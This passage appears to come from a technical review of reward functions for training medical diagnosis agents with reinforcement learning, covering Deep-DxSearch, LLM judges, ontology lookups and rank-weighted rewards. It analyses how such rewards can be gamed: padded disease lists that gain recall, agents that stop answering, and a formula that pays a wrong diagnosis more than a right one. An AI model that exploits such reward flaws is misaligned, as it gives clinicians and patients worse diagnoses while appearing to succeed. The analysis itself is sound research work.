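Another weakness of recall is that extra words don't lower the score. Zheng and colleagues illustrate Deep-DxSearch with a 51-year-old man whose confirmed diagnosis was acute myeloid leukemia. The agent's final list had five entries: acute myeloid leukemia, primary myelofibrosis, chronic myelomonocytic leukemia, T-cell prolymphocytic leukemia and primary central nervous system lymphoma. The next table compares this list with other possible answers, pooling the words of all the diseases in each answer.

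| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acute myeloid leukemia | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The agent's list of five | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Acute lymphoblastic leukemia | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Acute lymphoblastic leukemia, chronic myeloid leukemia | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The list of five gets full recall, and so would a list of five hundred that included the right disease. F1 removes the incentive to list more diseases by penalising surplus words, but it also penalises a sensible differential diagnosis. The agent's list, which has the right answer at the top, gets a lower F1 than an answer that names only the wrong type of leukemia.

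The last row is worse because neither disease in it is the patient's, yet together their names cover the whole reference, with "acute" coming from one and "myeloid" from the other. Comparing each listed disease with the reference separately would prevent this. Zheng and colleagues reduce the problem by scoring only the diseases that the agent highlights in its final answer. They also set the search reward to zero when the agent lists too many diseases.

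### The two overlap scores in Deep-DxSearch

Deep-DxSearch uses token overlap to score both the final diagnosis and the searches that lead to it:

diagnosis score = 0.2 + 0.6 × similarity

search score = ∛(matched fraction of the reference)

The first version of the paper describes the diagnosis similarity as identical to the search measure, so it is unclear whether the cube root applies to both. The instructions released with the *Deep-DxSearch* code specify a rule-based reward and a list of reference disease names, but don't define the similarity function either. For a patient with type 2 diabetes, an answer of "type 1 diabetes mellitus" would score 0.65 without the cube root and about 0.75 with it, while the correct answer scores 0.80.

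GRPO cancels this kind of rescaling, so compressing the similarity into the range from 0.2 to 0.8 has no effect by itself. But a badly formatted run scores 0, so the minimum of 0.2 means a well-formatted wrong answer normally scores higher, and the maximum of 0.8 leaves room for a bonus for useful searches.

The cube root, however, changes the spacing between scores. With a four-word reference, the matched fraction rises in equal steps of 0.25, but its cube root jumps to 0.63 at the first matching word, then rises to 0.79, 0.91 and 1. Zheng and colleagues chose this curve to encourage partial matches early in training, when searches rarely get anywhere near the right disease. The drawback later in training is that the last matching word adds only 0.09, even though it may be the one that separates type 2 from type 1.

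How much this matters depends on the rest of the group. Suppose four attempts at a case of type 2 diabetes search for type 2 diabetes mellitus, type 1 diabetes mellitus and two unrelated diseases. If the search score were the whole reward, the advantages would be:

| Search | Exact match | Matched fraction | Cube root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 2 diabetes mellitus | +1.73 | +1.26 | +1.09 |
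| Type 1 diabetes mellitus | −0.58 | +0.70 | +0.90 |
| Each unrelated disease | −0.58 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

With the cube root, the search for type 1 diabetes is encouraged nearly as much as the correct one. But if two attempts searched for type 2 and two for type 1, all three rules would give +1.00 to the type 2 searches and −1.00 to the type 1 searches, because the size of the gap between their scores wouldn't matter. A weak match grouped with three complete misses gets +1.73 with or without the cube root.

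The cube root therefore does little for early learning when the search score is the only reward. It has more effect when the program adds other rewards, as Deep-DxSearch does. The first matching word then adds 0.63 instead of 0.25, so it counts for more relative to the other rewards, while a final correction adds only 0.09 and is easily outweighed.

Lenient scoring is also easier to justify for searches than for final diagnoses. Reading about type 1 diabetes may help the agent rule it out, but giving it as the final diagnosis is a mistake.

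### What happened when researchers trained on overlap

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared exact match and F1 as rewards for agents that answer general-knowledge questions by searching Wikipedia. With a 7-billion-parameter model, exact-match accuracy was 42.2% after training on exact match and 39.1% after training on F1. Training on F1 even led to a lower F1 score, 47.1 compared with 49.6. It also made the answers grow longer, as one would expect from a reward that gives credit for additional matching words.

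The main problem was that agents trained on F1 stopped answering. A missing answer and a wrong one both scored zero, so the agent had no reason to attempt a hard question. Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 when a run contained no search and another 0.1 when it contained no answer. Accuracy rose to 42.9%, slightly above that of agents trained on exact match, and F1 rose to 52.5. Their main comparison adds these penalties only to the F1 reward, so some of the improvement may come from the penalties rather than partial credit. Deep-DxSearch gives 0.2 for a well-formed wrong diagnosis, which should also discourage an agent from withholding its answer.

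Another approach converts the overlap score into a verdict of right or wrong. *Med-U1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for open-ended medical questions. One version of its reward uses ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. An answer earns +1 if its ROUGE-L score exceeds 40 out of 100, and −1 otherwise.

Such a low threshold would be a serious mistake for disease names. "Type 1 diabetes mellitus" scores 75 against type 2, and "acute lymphoblastic leukemia" scores 67 against acute myeloid leukemia, so both would earn full credit, while "heart attack" would still fail against "myocardial infarction". Zhang and colleagues also tried exact match with a threshold of 70, and the average of the two measures with a threshold of 50.

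Med-U1's 7-billion-parameter model improved from 60.6 to 73.1 on exact match and from 20.0 to 39.2 on ROUGE-L. Training rewarded the model on these same measures, so the gains are weak evidence that it got better at medicine. Zhang and colleagues attribute the strong exact-match result mainly to a separate reward for putting the answer between the right tags.

### Strict and partial credit for billing codes

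The most direct medical test of partial credit comes from hospital billing. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to assign diagnosis-related groups, a set of more than 700 codes that determine what Medicare pays for a hospital stay. A code combines the principal diagnosis or procedure with the severity of any complications, so an answer can get one part right and the other wrong.

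The study compared three reward schemes on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. Each model first imitated examples from 2,362 cases and then trained with GRPO.

| | Strict | Balanced | Dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for the whole code | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward for the principal diagnosis only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reward for the complication level only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reward for a code that does not exist | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
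| Accuracy on the whole code | 40.1% | 38.1% | 38.5% |
| Accuracy on the principal diagnosis | 52.8% | 52.1% | 52.5% |
| Accuracy on the complication level | 47.6% | 48.2% | 47.8% |

The strict reward gave the best accuracy on whole codes, and partial credit barely improved the parts it rewarded. The paper attributes this to denser rewards letting the model settle too early on a strategy that is easy to improve but limited. The reward values make this plausible, because under the dense scheme a model that always finds the principal diagnosis but never the complication level receives three quarters of the maximum reward without getting any whole code right.

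The differences are small, though. With 26,244 test cases, a gap of 1.6 points is too large to be explained by which cases happened to be chosen, but the paper gives only one result per scheme, and a repeated training run might differ by as much. With the balanced reward, at least one of eight attempts was also right more often, in 51.3% of cases compared with 49.1% for the strict reward.

When all attempts in a group received the same score, the study sampled new attempts until the scores differed. This raised accuracy from 38.5% to 39.2% at best, and one variant reduced it to 20.3%. Imitation mattered far more, because without it the models learned the answer format but never produced a correct code.

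The warning about partial credit probably applies to diagnosis too, at least for an agent that already gets some cases right. It may be even stronger for word overlap, because a correct principal diagnosis is part of the right billing code, whereas an agent that answers "Alzheimer's disease" for a patient with Crohn's disease gets credit for the word "disease" without having any part of the diagnosis right.

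The success of the strict reward is harder to transfer. Billing codes have no synonyms, so a strict comparison never rejects a correct code for its wording, but it would often reject a correct disease name written in free text. The model also received the account of the hospital stay all at once and ordered no tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about long runs in which success is much rarer.

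### When word matching is good enough

Word matching is defensible when each answer has only one accepted form. *CURE-Med* (2026) uses exact match for closed-ended medical questions and has GPT-4.1 grade the open-ended ones. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) writes every diagnosis as a fixed three-token code, which removes the problem of synonyms. The paper also notes that, for patients with several diagnoses, exact match gives no extra reward when attempts find different correct diagnoses instead of all repeating the same one.

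Free-text names come close to this if a program first maps both to standard terms. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" then get the same term, while type 1 and type 2 diabetes get different ones. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) calculates F1 over concepts from the Unified Medical Language System, a large catalogue of medical vocabulary, and combines it with a language-model judge. The paper attributes a three-point gain in exact-match accuracy to the concept score, because it catches swapped medical terms that the judge misses. The method depends on correct mapping, and about one in seven of the audited Deep-DxSearch codes was wrong.

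*GLoC-EHR* (2026) also matches words, but it gives rare words more weight and requires a match on an anchor word. It uses this rule to check whether the evidence a model cites appears in the patient's record. "Acute on chronic renal failure" and "acute on chronic heart failure" share four of their five words, but the rule rejects the pair because "renal" has no match.

This would stop "disease" from earning much credit, but it wouldn't help with "heart attack". It might not separate the two types of diabetes either, since the digit that distinguishes them is common. These cases require some knowledge of what the names mean, so Zhan and colleagues have a language model grade each match as full (1.0), core (0.85) or partial (0.50).

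## Scoring a diagnosis by its meaning and its place in a ranked list

A semantic matcher compares the meanings of two disease names instead of the words they share. It uses a language model, a medical ontology (a structured catalogue of diseases with synonyms and parent-child relations), or both.

### A yes or no from a language model

The simplest semantic matcher is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the answer and the reference name the same disease, as GPT-4o did for HuatuoGPT-o1. Hua and colleagues need slightly more, because their pathology agent returns a ranked list of up to ten diseases. Their judge, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, handles each list in three steps:

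1. It works out which disease the reference and each listed name refer to.
2. It compares the listed diseases with the reference one at a time.
3. It returns "true" and the position of the match, or "false" if nothing on the list is the same disease. A related or easily confused disease counts as false.

Using a language model as the judge removes the two worst errors of word matching, since a competent judge accepts synonyms and ignores shared words such as "disease". The errors it adds are harder to predict. The judge may fail to recognize a rare disease or wrongly accept a vague answer, and it can miscount when scoring a ranked list. Hua and colleagues tried a 7-billion-parameter judge to save money. It nearly halved the cost of judging but made severe counting errors and wrong judgements. The larger judge occupied four of their eight graphics processors for the whole 40-hour training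 run.

The judge's prompt also affects which diagnoses count as "the same". During training, the judge accepted only an identical diagnosis. For the final test, three other models judged the answers under a prompt that also accepted "a close approximation", so an answer that received no reward in training could count as correct in the test.

### Grading the match

A yes/no verdict leaves no room for an answer that is nearly right. Zhan and colleagues have their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, choose among four grades.

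| Grade | Weight | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 1.00 | The same fully specified disease, in any wording |
| Core | 0.85 | The same underlying disease, but a detail such as subtype, site, cause or stage is missing or wrong |
| Partial | 0.50 | Only a component of the diagnosis, such as the microbe responsible or a complication |
| None | 0 | No valid match; a shared organ or broad disease family is not enough |

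The judge first splits both texts into separate conditions, then pairs them so that each condition is used at most once. Let *s* be the sum of the weights of the pairs, *n* the number of conditions in the answer and *m* the number in the reference. The score is

*u* = *s* / (0.3*n* + 0.7*m*)

A missed condition therefore costs more than a surplus one. A score below 0.85 then earns nothing, and any other score normally earns full credit for the diagnosis. (A separate rule reduces the reward if the agent gathered too little evidence.)

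| Reference | Answer | *u* | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One disease | Full match | 1.00 | 1 |
| One disease | Core match | 0.85 | 1 |
| One disease | Partial match | 0.50 | 0 |
| One disease | Full match plus an unrelated disease | 0.77 | 0 |
| Two diseases | Full match for one of them | 0.59 | 0 |
| Two diseases | Full match for both plus an unrelated disease | 0.87 | 1 |

The cut-off therefore turns the four grades into something close to a yes/no reward. This helps under GRPO, because a partial match in a group of failures can't earn an advantage of +1.73 just by being better than the rest. It also stops the agent from adding a second guess to a single diagnosis. However, a core match earns as much as a full one, so the agent has no incentive to get the details right.

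The test results fit this. The trained agent's accuracy is 37.1% when core matches count as correct, but 15.3% when every condition needs a full match, so nearly three fifths of the accepted cases had at least one detail missing or wrong. HealthGPT-Pro-27B, a larger medical model without this training, did worse on the lenient measure (34.5%) but better on the strict one (18.1%). The reward may not be the cause of the trained agent's lower strict score, because the larger model may know more medicine, and reinforcement learning did raise strict accuracy from the 9.0% reached by imitation. The choice between the two models would still depend on which measure matters for the patients involved.

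### Backing the judge with disease catalogues

A judge will reject a correct diagnosis if it does not recognize the synonym used. Zhan and colleagues therefore look up both diagnoses in stored copies of three ontologies (MedGen, MONDO and Orphanet's ORDO) when the judge's score is below 0.85. If at least two ontologies list the names as equivalent, the grade rises to full. It rises to core if only one ontology does, if the diagnoses are parent and child, or if ORDO lists them as subtypes of the same disorder.

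To test this, they drew 100 pairs of diagnoses from ORDO and fixed in advance the reward each pair should receive. The last two columns show the average reward from GPT-4.1-mini.

| Answer compared with the reference | Pairs | Intended reward | Judge alone | Judge with ontologies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym | 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| More specific form of the disease | 20 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
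| Broader form of the disease | 20 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Another subtype of the same disease | 10 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Another disease in the same small group | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Unrelated disease | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ontologies remove nearly all the wrongful rejections. They also add an error, because the lookup can raise a grade but never lower one, except that credit is halved if the judge accepts a match between two diseases that the ontologies place far apart. An average of 0.17 in the fifth row means that about two of the ten pairs received 0.85 for naming a different disease. The pairs and part of the lookup both come from ORDO, so Zhan and colleagues rightly describe this as partly a test of self-consistency.

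The fourth row is the most debatable. The judge alone marked the wrong subtype as the wrong disease in nearly every pair. Adding the ontologies reversed that result, and after the cut-off at 0.85 is applied, the wrong subtype earns full credit.

Other researchers set different rules for broader and more specific answers. The scoring protocol for RareArena, the rare-disease collection, gives partial credit for a broader answer but none for a more specific one. The protocol for MeDxAgent, another diagnostic system, accepts more specific answers and rejects broader ones. Zhan and colleagues rebuilt both protocols and ran them on the same 100 pairs. In the RareArena version, the judge followed the rule for only 5 of the 20 more specific answers, so putting a rule in the prompt does not guarantee that the judge will apply it.

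An ontology can also make the reference diagnosis too broad. One case record in the TrustMed-RL data gives the diagnosis as adenomatoid odontogenic tumor, a specific growth in the jaw, but gives the corresponding Orphanet name as "Rare odontogenic tumor". A different odontogenic tumor would be a wrong answer under the first name but could be scored as correct under the second.

### Counting shared concepts

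An ontology can also replace the judge's comparison. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* computes F1 over medical concepts. A program called scispaCy finds the concepts in the answer and in the reference, and gives each one its identifier from the Unified Medical Language System. If scispaCy recognises the names correctly, acute lymphoblastic leukemia scores 0 against acute myeloid leukemia, compared with 0.67 under word overlap. A list of five diseases that includes the right one has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33.

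The weak point is recognizing the concepts in the text. On a labelled clinical sample, 78% of the concepts that scispaCy reported were right, and it found 67% of those present. If its misses on two different wordings were independent, it would find the shared concept in both only about 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67). Identical wordings are more likely to match, but exact matching already handles those. The score also doesn't account for what a sentence states about a concept. For example, "this is not appendicitis" and "this is appendicitis" both contain the concept of appendicitis.

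The experiment used clinical exam questions that a 3.8-billion-parameter model had to answer in its own words, so it tested the score on short medical answers and not on an agent's diagnoses. The full reward gave a weight of 0.6 to an LLM judge, 0.3 to concept F1 and 0.1 to a penalty for padding and repetition. Accuracy on 500 test questions was:

| Training | Exact-match accuracy |
| --- | --- |
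| Imitation only | 68.0% |
| GRPO, judge without concepts | 66.7% |
| GRPO, concepts without judge | 59.2% |
| GRPO, both | 70.0% |

Concept overlap alone was worse than imitation. The three-point gain from adding it to the judge is not statistically significant with 500 questions (*p* = 0.18).

The judge reward in this comparison may also have been weaker than necessary. The judge assigns probabilities to the scores 0 to 5, and the published formula turns them into a reward of 1 − *H* / log₂ 6, where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. This reward depends only on the judge's certainty, so an answer that the judge scores 0 with certainty gets the same reward as one it scores 5 with certainty. If the training code follows the formula, part of the benefit from adding concepts may come from correcting this flaw.

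### Distance in a disease graph

Concept overlap treats every wrong disease as equally wrong. Hsu and colleagues use PrimeKG to measure how far off an answer is. PrimeKG is a large graph that links diseases to one another and to genes, drugs and symptoms. A retrieval model matches the agent's leading diagnosis and the reference diagnosis to points in the graph, and a program counts the links on the shortest path between them. A distance of zero means the agent has the right disease.

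They use this distance mainly to choose examples for imitation. Suppose the leading diagnosis in a five-turn run is 4, 3, 2, 5 and 6 links from the reference at successive turns. The program keeps the run up to the latest turn at which the distance is no greater than at the start, which is turn 3. If every later turn is further away than the first guess, it discards the run. This keeps useful early steps from runs that end in the wrong diagnosis, whereas checking only the final answer would discard them.

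For reinforcement learning, Hsu and colleagues reward the final diagnosis as right or wrong and use graph distance only to gate the reward for tests. That seems sensible, because distance is a better measure of progress than of whether an answer is acceptable. Distance can also be inaccurate. Matching a name to the wrong point in the graph can place the answer anywhere. Researchers have also recorded more links for well-studied diseases, which can make them look close to many others. If paths can run through symptoms, two unrelated diseases that both cause fever are only two links apart.

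More fundamentally, the distance between two diagnoses in a catalogue or graph may not reflect how similar they are in treatment or danger. Ischaemic stroke, caused by a clot, and haemorrhagic stroke, caused by a bleed, may well sit side by side in a catalogue, but a drug that dissolves clots can save a patient with the first and kill a patient with the second. A ruptured ectopic pregnancy and a ruptured spleen belong to different parts of a catalogue, yet both cause internal bleeding and may need emergency surgery. Partial credit based on classification would therefore give too much credit for the dangerous confusion between strokes and too little for confusing the two ruptures, which at least gets the patient to an operating theatre.

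### How often judges agree with physicians

Raw agreement between a judge and a physician can mislead, because two raters who accept most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Hua and colleagues had one human expert read 50 cases and compared the verdicts with those of three LLM judges. Kappa averaged 0.72 for whether the right disease was anywhere in the list and 0.65 for whether the final diagnosis was right. Judging the final diagnosis is harder because it more often depends on fine distinctions between related diseases. The expert and the judges each accepted somewhat under 40% of final diagnoses, and at that rate a kappa of 0.65 corresponds to agreement on about 83% of verdicts. Because only one expert read the cases,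 we can't tell how much of the disagreement is judge error and how much is the ordinary disagreement between two pathologists.

In a larger check by Hsu and colleagues, a clinician assessed 300 trajectories from 100 cases without knowing which model had produced them or how GPT-4o had graded them. The clinician and GPT-4o agreed on 91% of diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.81. GPT-4o scored each of the three models three or four points higher than the clinician did, but both ranked the models in the same order.

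For a reward, the direction of the errors matters as much as their number. The clinician accepted 169 of the 300 diagnoses and GPT-4o accepted 180. They disagreed on 27, which implies that GPT-4o accepted about 19 answers that the clinician rejected and rejected about 8 that the clinician accepted. GPT-4o thus accepted roughly one in seven of the answers the clinician rejected. Suppose that GRPO samples four attempts at a case and all four are wrong. If the judge's errors were independent, nearly half of such groups would contain at least one accepted answer, and if only one were accepted, it would get an advantage of +1.73. The true share is probably lower, because attempts at the same case often repeat the same wrong diagnosis. But in the hardest cases, where the agent is nearly always wrong, such mistakes supply most of the training signal.

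To test difficult matches, Zhan and colleagues had two senior physicians and two further language models grade the 200 pairs on which eight candidate judges disagreed most. The researchers kept the 139 pairs for which a physician and at least one other rater agreed on a grade. GPT-4.1-mini gave exactly the same grade in 46.0% of them and GPT-5-mini in 51.1%. Adding the ontologies changed neither figure, although it had almost eliminated the errors on the pairs drawn from ORDO. Because the pairs were chosen for being difficult, these percentages are a poor guide to performance on ordinary ones. The results suggest that ontologies help most with questions a catalogue can answer, and much less with matches on which judges disagree.

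The first two studies checked models that scored the final test. Hua and colleagues' figures don't cover Qwen2.5-32B, which supplied the training reward. The model Hsu and colleagues trained for their check learned by imitation, without a reward from GPT-4o. So neither check shows how accurate a judge remains after an agent has trained on its verdicts.

### Rewarding the right place in the list

Doctors usually consider several diseases before settling on one, and a yes/no reward for a list encourages the agent to name as many as it can. Hua and colleagues make the reward depend on where the right disease stands. If it is in position *i* of a list of *n* diseases, the reward is

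*R* = exp(−*i*/τ) / [exp(−1/τ) + exp(−2/τ) + … + exp(−*n*/τ)]

and if it is missing, the reward is zero. The setting τ (tau) controls how steeply the reward falls. For a list of three diseases:

| Position of the right disease | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Third | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Hua and colleagues prove that the reward is higher when the right disease comes earlier in a list of the same length, and when the list is shorter but the disease's position is unchanged.

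The penalty for longer lists is much weaker when τ is lower. When the right disease is ranked first, extending the list from three diseases to ten reduces the reward from 0.73 to 0.71 if τ is 0.8, and from 0.56 to 0.49 if τ is 1.5. Hua and colleagues therefore use 0.8 for cases with only the opening information, when a broad list is useful, and 1.5 for cases with test results, when the agent should narrow the list.

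Even so, the formula never favours a broad list in expectation. Suppose the agent thinks that three diseases have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Listing all three in that order has an expected reward of 0.44 when τ is 0.8:

0.5 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.44

Listing only the first has an expected reward of 0.50. Whatever the probabilities, no list has a higher expected reward than the most probable disease alone, because the expected reward is a weighted average of the listed diseases' probabilities, and an average can't exceed its largest value. An agent that fully optimised this reward would always name only one disease. In practice the lists stayed long, probably because the prompt asks for a differential diagnosis and training stopped well before the reward was fully optimised.

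The researchers compared four versions of the reward on 386 test cases. "In the list" is the share of cases in which the first list contained the right disease, and "final accuracy" is the share in which the agent put it first after seeing test results.

| Reward | In the list | Final accuracy | Average length of first list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary: 1 for a match anywhere in the list | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
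| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 with test results | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

As expected, the binary reward produced lists close to the limit of ten, but it did little to improve the final diagnosis. A model of the same size trained only by imitation reached 30.1% on the final diagnosis, although its first list contained the right disease in just 49.6% of cases. So the binary reward mainly taught the agent to cover more possibilities.

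Changing τ with the stage of the case raised final accuracy by almost seven points over the binary reward and shortened the lists by about two diseases. Oddly, neither fixed setting achieved much of this gain, perhaps because the agent needs both a first list that contains the disease and some pressure to choose well afterwards, and each fixed setting supplies only one. But the paper gives a single result for each version, so some of the difference may come from a lucky training run.

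Hua and colleagues' binary reward gives 1 for a match in any position, so it is not, as they state, the limiting case of their formula when τ approaches zero. In that limit, a right answer earns 1 in first place and 0 anywhere else. A very large τ doesn't produce the binary reward either, because every position then earns 1/*n*.

Because of this slip, none of the four versions rewarded only first place, which is what final accuracy counts and what the true limiting case would reward. A changing τ beat a reward for a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list, but we don't know whether it would beat the simpler rule of rewarding only a correct first answer, at least after the test results are in.

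### Patients with several correct diagnoses

The cases so far have mostly involved one disease. A patient in hospital with heart failure may also have kidney disease and diabetes, and all three diagnoses are correct. Zhan and colleagues expect one answer to name every condition, and their formula penalises leaving out a condition more than adding an extra one. When a patient has two conditions, finding only one earns nothing, so the agent gets no signal that its answer was half right.

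*Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* instead has each attempt in a group name one diagnosis. A correct attempt earns 1 divided by the number of attempts that gave the same diagnosis, and a wrong attempt earns 0. The group's total reward therefore equals the number of different correct diagnoses.

Suppose four attempts at this patient's case produce heart failure three times and kidney disease once. An ordinary reward gives each attempt 1, so every advantage is zero. The coverage reward changes this:

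| Diagnosis | Attempts | Reward for each | Advantage of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart failure | 3 | 0.33 | −0.58 |
| Kidney disease | 1 | 1.00 | +1.73 |

Training now makes kidney disease more likely, as intended, but it also makes heart failure less likely even though that diagnosis is correct. This may be harmless when the system combines many attempts, because heart failure regains its reward once it becomes rare among them. The reward would be a poor choice for an agent that examines the patient once and gives one answer, because that answer should name the most important disease every time. If the fourth attempt had been wrong instead, the advantages would have been +0.58 for each heart failure attempt and −1.73 for the error, the same as with an ordinary reward.

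The coverage reward can't help with a diagnosis that no attempt mentions, such as diabetes here. For these, the method adds a form of imitation. It keeps the reasoning from an attempt, replaces the final diagnosis with another correct one, and trains the model to produce that answer. This gives the model a training signal for the missed diagnosis, but it can also train the model to write "diabetes" after a paragraph arguing for heart failure, which is a problem for a doctor who relies on the written reasoning.

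The experiments also test a different task from diagnosing a new patient. The model predicts the diagnosis codes of a patient's next hospital visit from those of earlier visits, without asking questions or ordering tests. On MIMIC-IV, its thirty highest-ranked predictions contained 46.5% of the codes recorded at the next visit. The coverage reward counts each code equally, so predicting already known diabetes earns as much as predicting a new heart attack.

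## Rewarding the search for medical evidence

A reward based only on the final diagnosis gives four failed attempts at a case the same score, even if one found a nearly identical earlier patient and the others found nothing useful. Zheng and colleagues therefore reward Deep-DxSearch for its searches as well as its answers.

### Five actions and three collections

The agent reads a description of the patient and then chooses among five actions.

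| Action | What the agent writes | What it gets back | Limit per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason | Its analysis so far | Nothing | None |
| Look up | Up to ten disease names | Typical symptoms of each disease | 1 |
| Match | A list of symptoms | Similar earlier patients, with their diagnoses | 3 |
| Search | Up to three questions for Wikipedia, PubMed or textbooks | Summaries of the documents found | 2 |
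| Diagnose | Up to five diseases | Nothing, and the run ends | 1 |

The look-up action draws on profiles of 16,371 diseases, with 257,022 links between diseases and symptoms. The match action draws on about 155,000 patient records, of which about 62% come from published case reports and 34% from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital dataset. The search action covers 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, 3.3 million Wikipedia entries and 18 textbooks. A separate language model with 235 billion parameters condenses long documents before the agent reads them, so comparisons that list Deep-DxSearch as a 14-billion-parameter system omit most of the parameters it uses.

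A program scores how well an earlier patient's record matches the agent's query. For each symptom in the query, it finds the most similar symptom in the record, then averages these similarities. If the agent searches for fever and joint pain, and the closest symptoms in a record have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the record scores 0.7. Extra symptoms in the record never lower the score, so records with long symptom lists have an advantage.

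The reward is supposed to teach the agent skills such as choosing which symptoms to leave out of a query. In the case of the 51-year-old man with acute myeloid leukemia, the agent's first match query listed six findings, including an aortic aneurysm and pouches in the bowel wall, and returned a scattered set of cancers and blood-vessel diseases. The agent then cut the query to low platelets, high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and this time the results included a patient with acute myeloid leukemia.

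### The complete reward

A program first checks the format. The run must contain exactly one diagnosis block with at least one disease marked in the required way, must stay within the limit on match queries, and must pair every query with a result. Any violation makes the whole reward zero. A run that passes gets three scores.

- **Matching score, *M*.** The agent earns 0.5 if any returned record has the reference diagnosis, and pays 0.1 for each match query, up to 0.3. One successful query therefore gives 0.4, and one failed query −0.1. A diversity factor sets *M* to zero if two successive queries differ by fewer than two symptoms.
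- **Search score, *S*.** This is the cube root of the token overlap between the reference and the diseases named in the agent's search queries.
- **Diagnosis score, *D*.** This is 0.2 + 0.6 × similarity + *M*, where the similarity compares the final answer with the reference.

The reward is a weighted sum, cut off below 0 and above 1:

reward = *w*S × *S* + *w*M × *M* + *w*D × *D*

Zheng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning because their base models could already follow instructions. When they trained on all three scores at once, the model optimized one but not the others, whatever weights they tried. They settled on four training stages.

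| Stage | Search weight | Matching weight | Diagnosis weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Search | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2. Matching | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3. Diagnosis | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 4. Combined | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

This sum counts the matching score twice, once by itself and once within the diagnosis score. Its effective weight in the last stage is therefore 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the largest of the three.

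If a match query has probability *p* of returning the reference diagnosis for the first time, it changes *M* by 0.5*p* − 0.1 on average, which is positive when *p* exceeds 20%. Early in training, the twenty most similar records included the right diagnosis about 26% of the time, so a query already raised *M* on average. This gave the agent a reason to make one whether or not it needed the result to diagnose the patient.

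The final answers improved more during the matching stage than during the diagnosis stage. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence for guiding the intermediate steps. But every matched record comes with a diagnosis, so the answers may have improved because an agent that learns to retrieve the right record also retrieves the answer.

### When a wrong diagnosis earns more than a right one

Take two attempts at the leukemia case. In run A, the agent searches the literature for acute myeloid leukemia, makes no match query, and gives the correct diagnosis. In run B, it makes the same search, finds a patient with acute myeloid leukemia on its first match query, and then diagnoses primary myelofibrosis, which shares no word with the reference diagnosis.

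| | Run A: right diagnosis, no match query | Run B: wrong diagnosis, one successful match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *S* | 1 | 1 |
| *M* | 0 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| *D* | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Reward in the combined stage | 0.30 + 0 + 0.32 = **0.62** | 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.24 = **0.66** |
| Reward in the diagnosis stage | 0.05 + 0 + 0.72 = **0.77** | 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.54 = **0.61** |

With the combined weights, run B scores higher than run A despite its wrong diagnosis. A successful match adds 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, while replacing a wholly wrong diagnosis with the right one adds only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In general, run B scores higher whenever the matching weight is more than half the diagnosis weight. Cutting the matching weight from 0.3 to 0.2 would produce a tie, and anything lower would put the right diagnosis ahead.

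GRPO rescales reward differences within a group, so even a difference of 0.04 can produce large advantages. If two of four attempts follow run A and two follow run B, the correct diagnoses get an advantage of −1.00 and the wrong ones +1.00. The distortion is much smaller when the group's rewards vary more. If the group instead contains one of each run, a correct diagnosis with a successful match (reward 0.90) and a wrong one with no match query (reward 0.38), run A gets −0.11 and run B gets +0.11.

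This follows from the published formula, but Zheng and colleagues don't report an agent that behaved like run B. Such agents are probably rare, because an agent that has just retrieved a patient with acute myeloid leukemia can raise its reward from 0.66 to 0.90 by naming that disease. The formula is more likely to affect agents like the one in run A, because training would push an agent to query the patient database even when it already has the correct diagnosis.

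### Accuracy after training

In the current version of the paper, the 14-billion-parameter agent names the reference diagnosis first in 42.2% of common-disease cases and 52.5% of rare-disease cases. Stronger general models did much worse in the first version's comparison. GPT-4o, with access to the same collections, reached 24.0% on common diseases and 25.6% on rare ones, and DeepSeek-R1, without access, reached 23.1% and 19.6%.

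The first version also separates the effect of the tools from the effect of training. These are its top-1 accuracies, in percent, for the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Test set | No tools | Tools, no training | Tools and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-IV, common diseases | 8.8 | 13.2 | 35.2 |
| PMC-Patients | 17.7 | 24.4 | 40.3 |
| MedDialog | 17.9 | 24.7 | 48.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, rare diseases | 7.9 | 16.5 | 52.1 |
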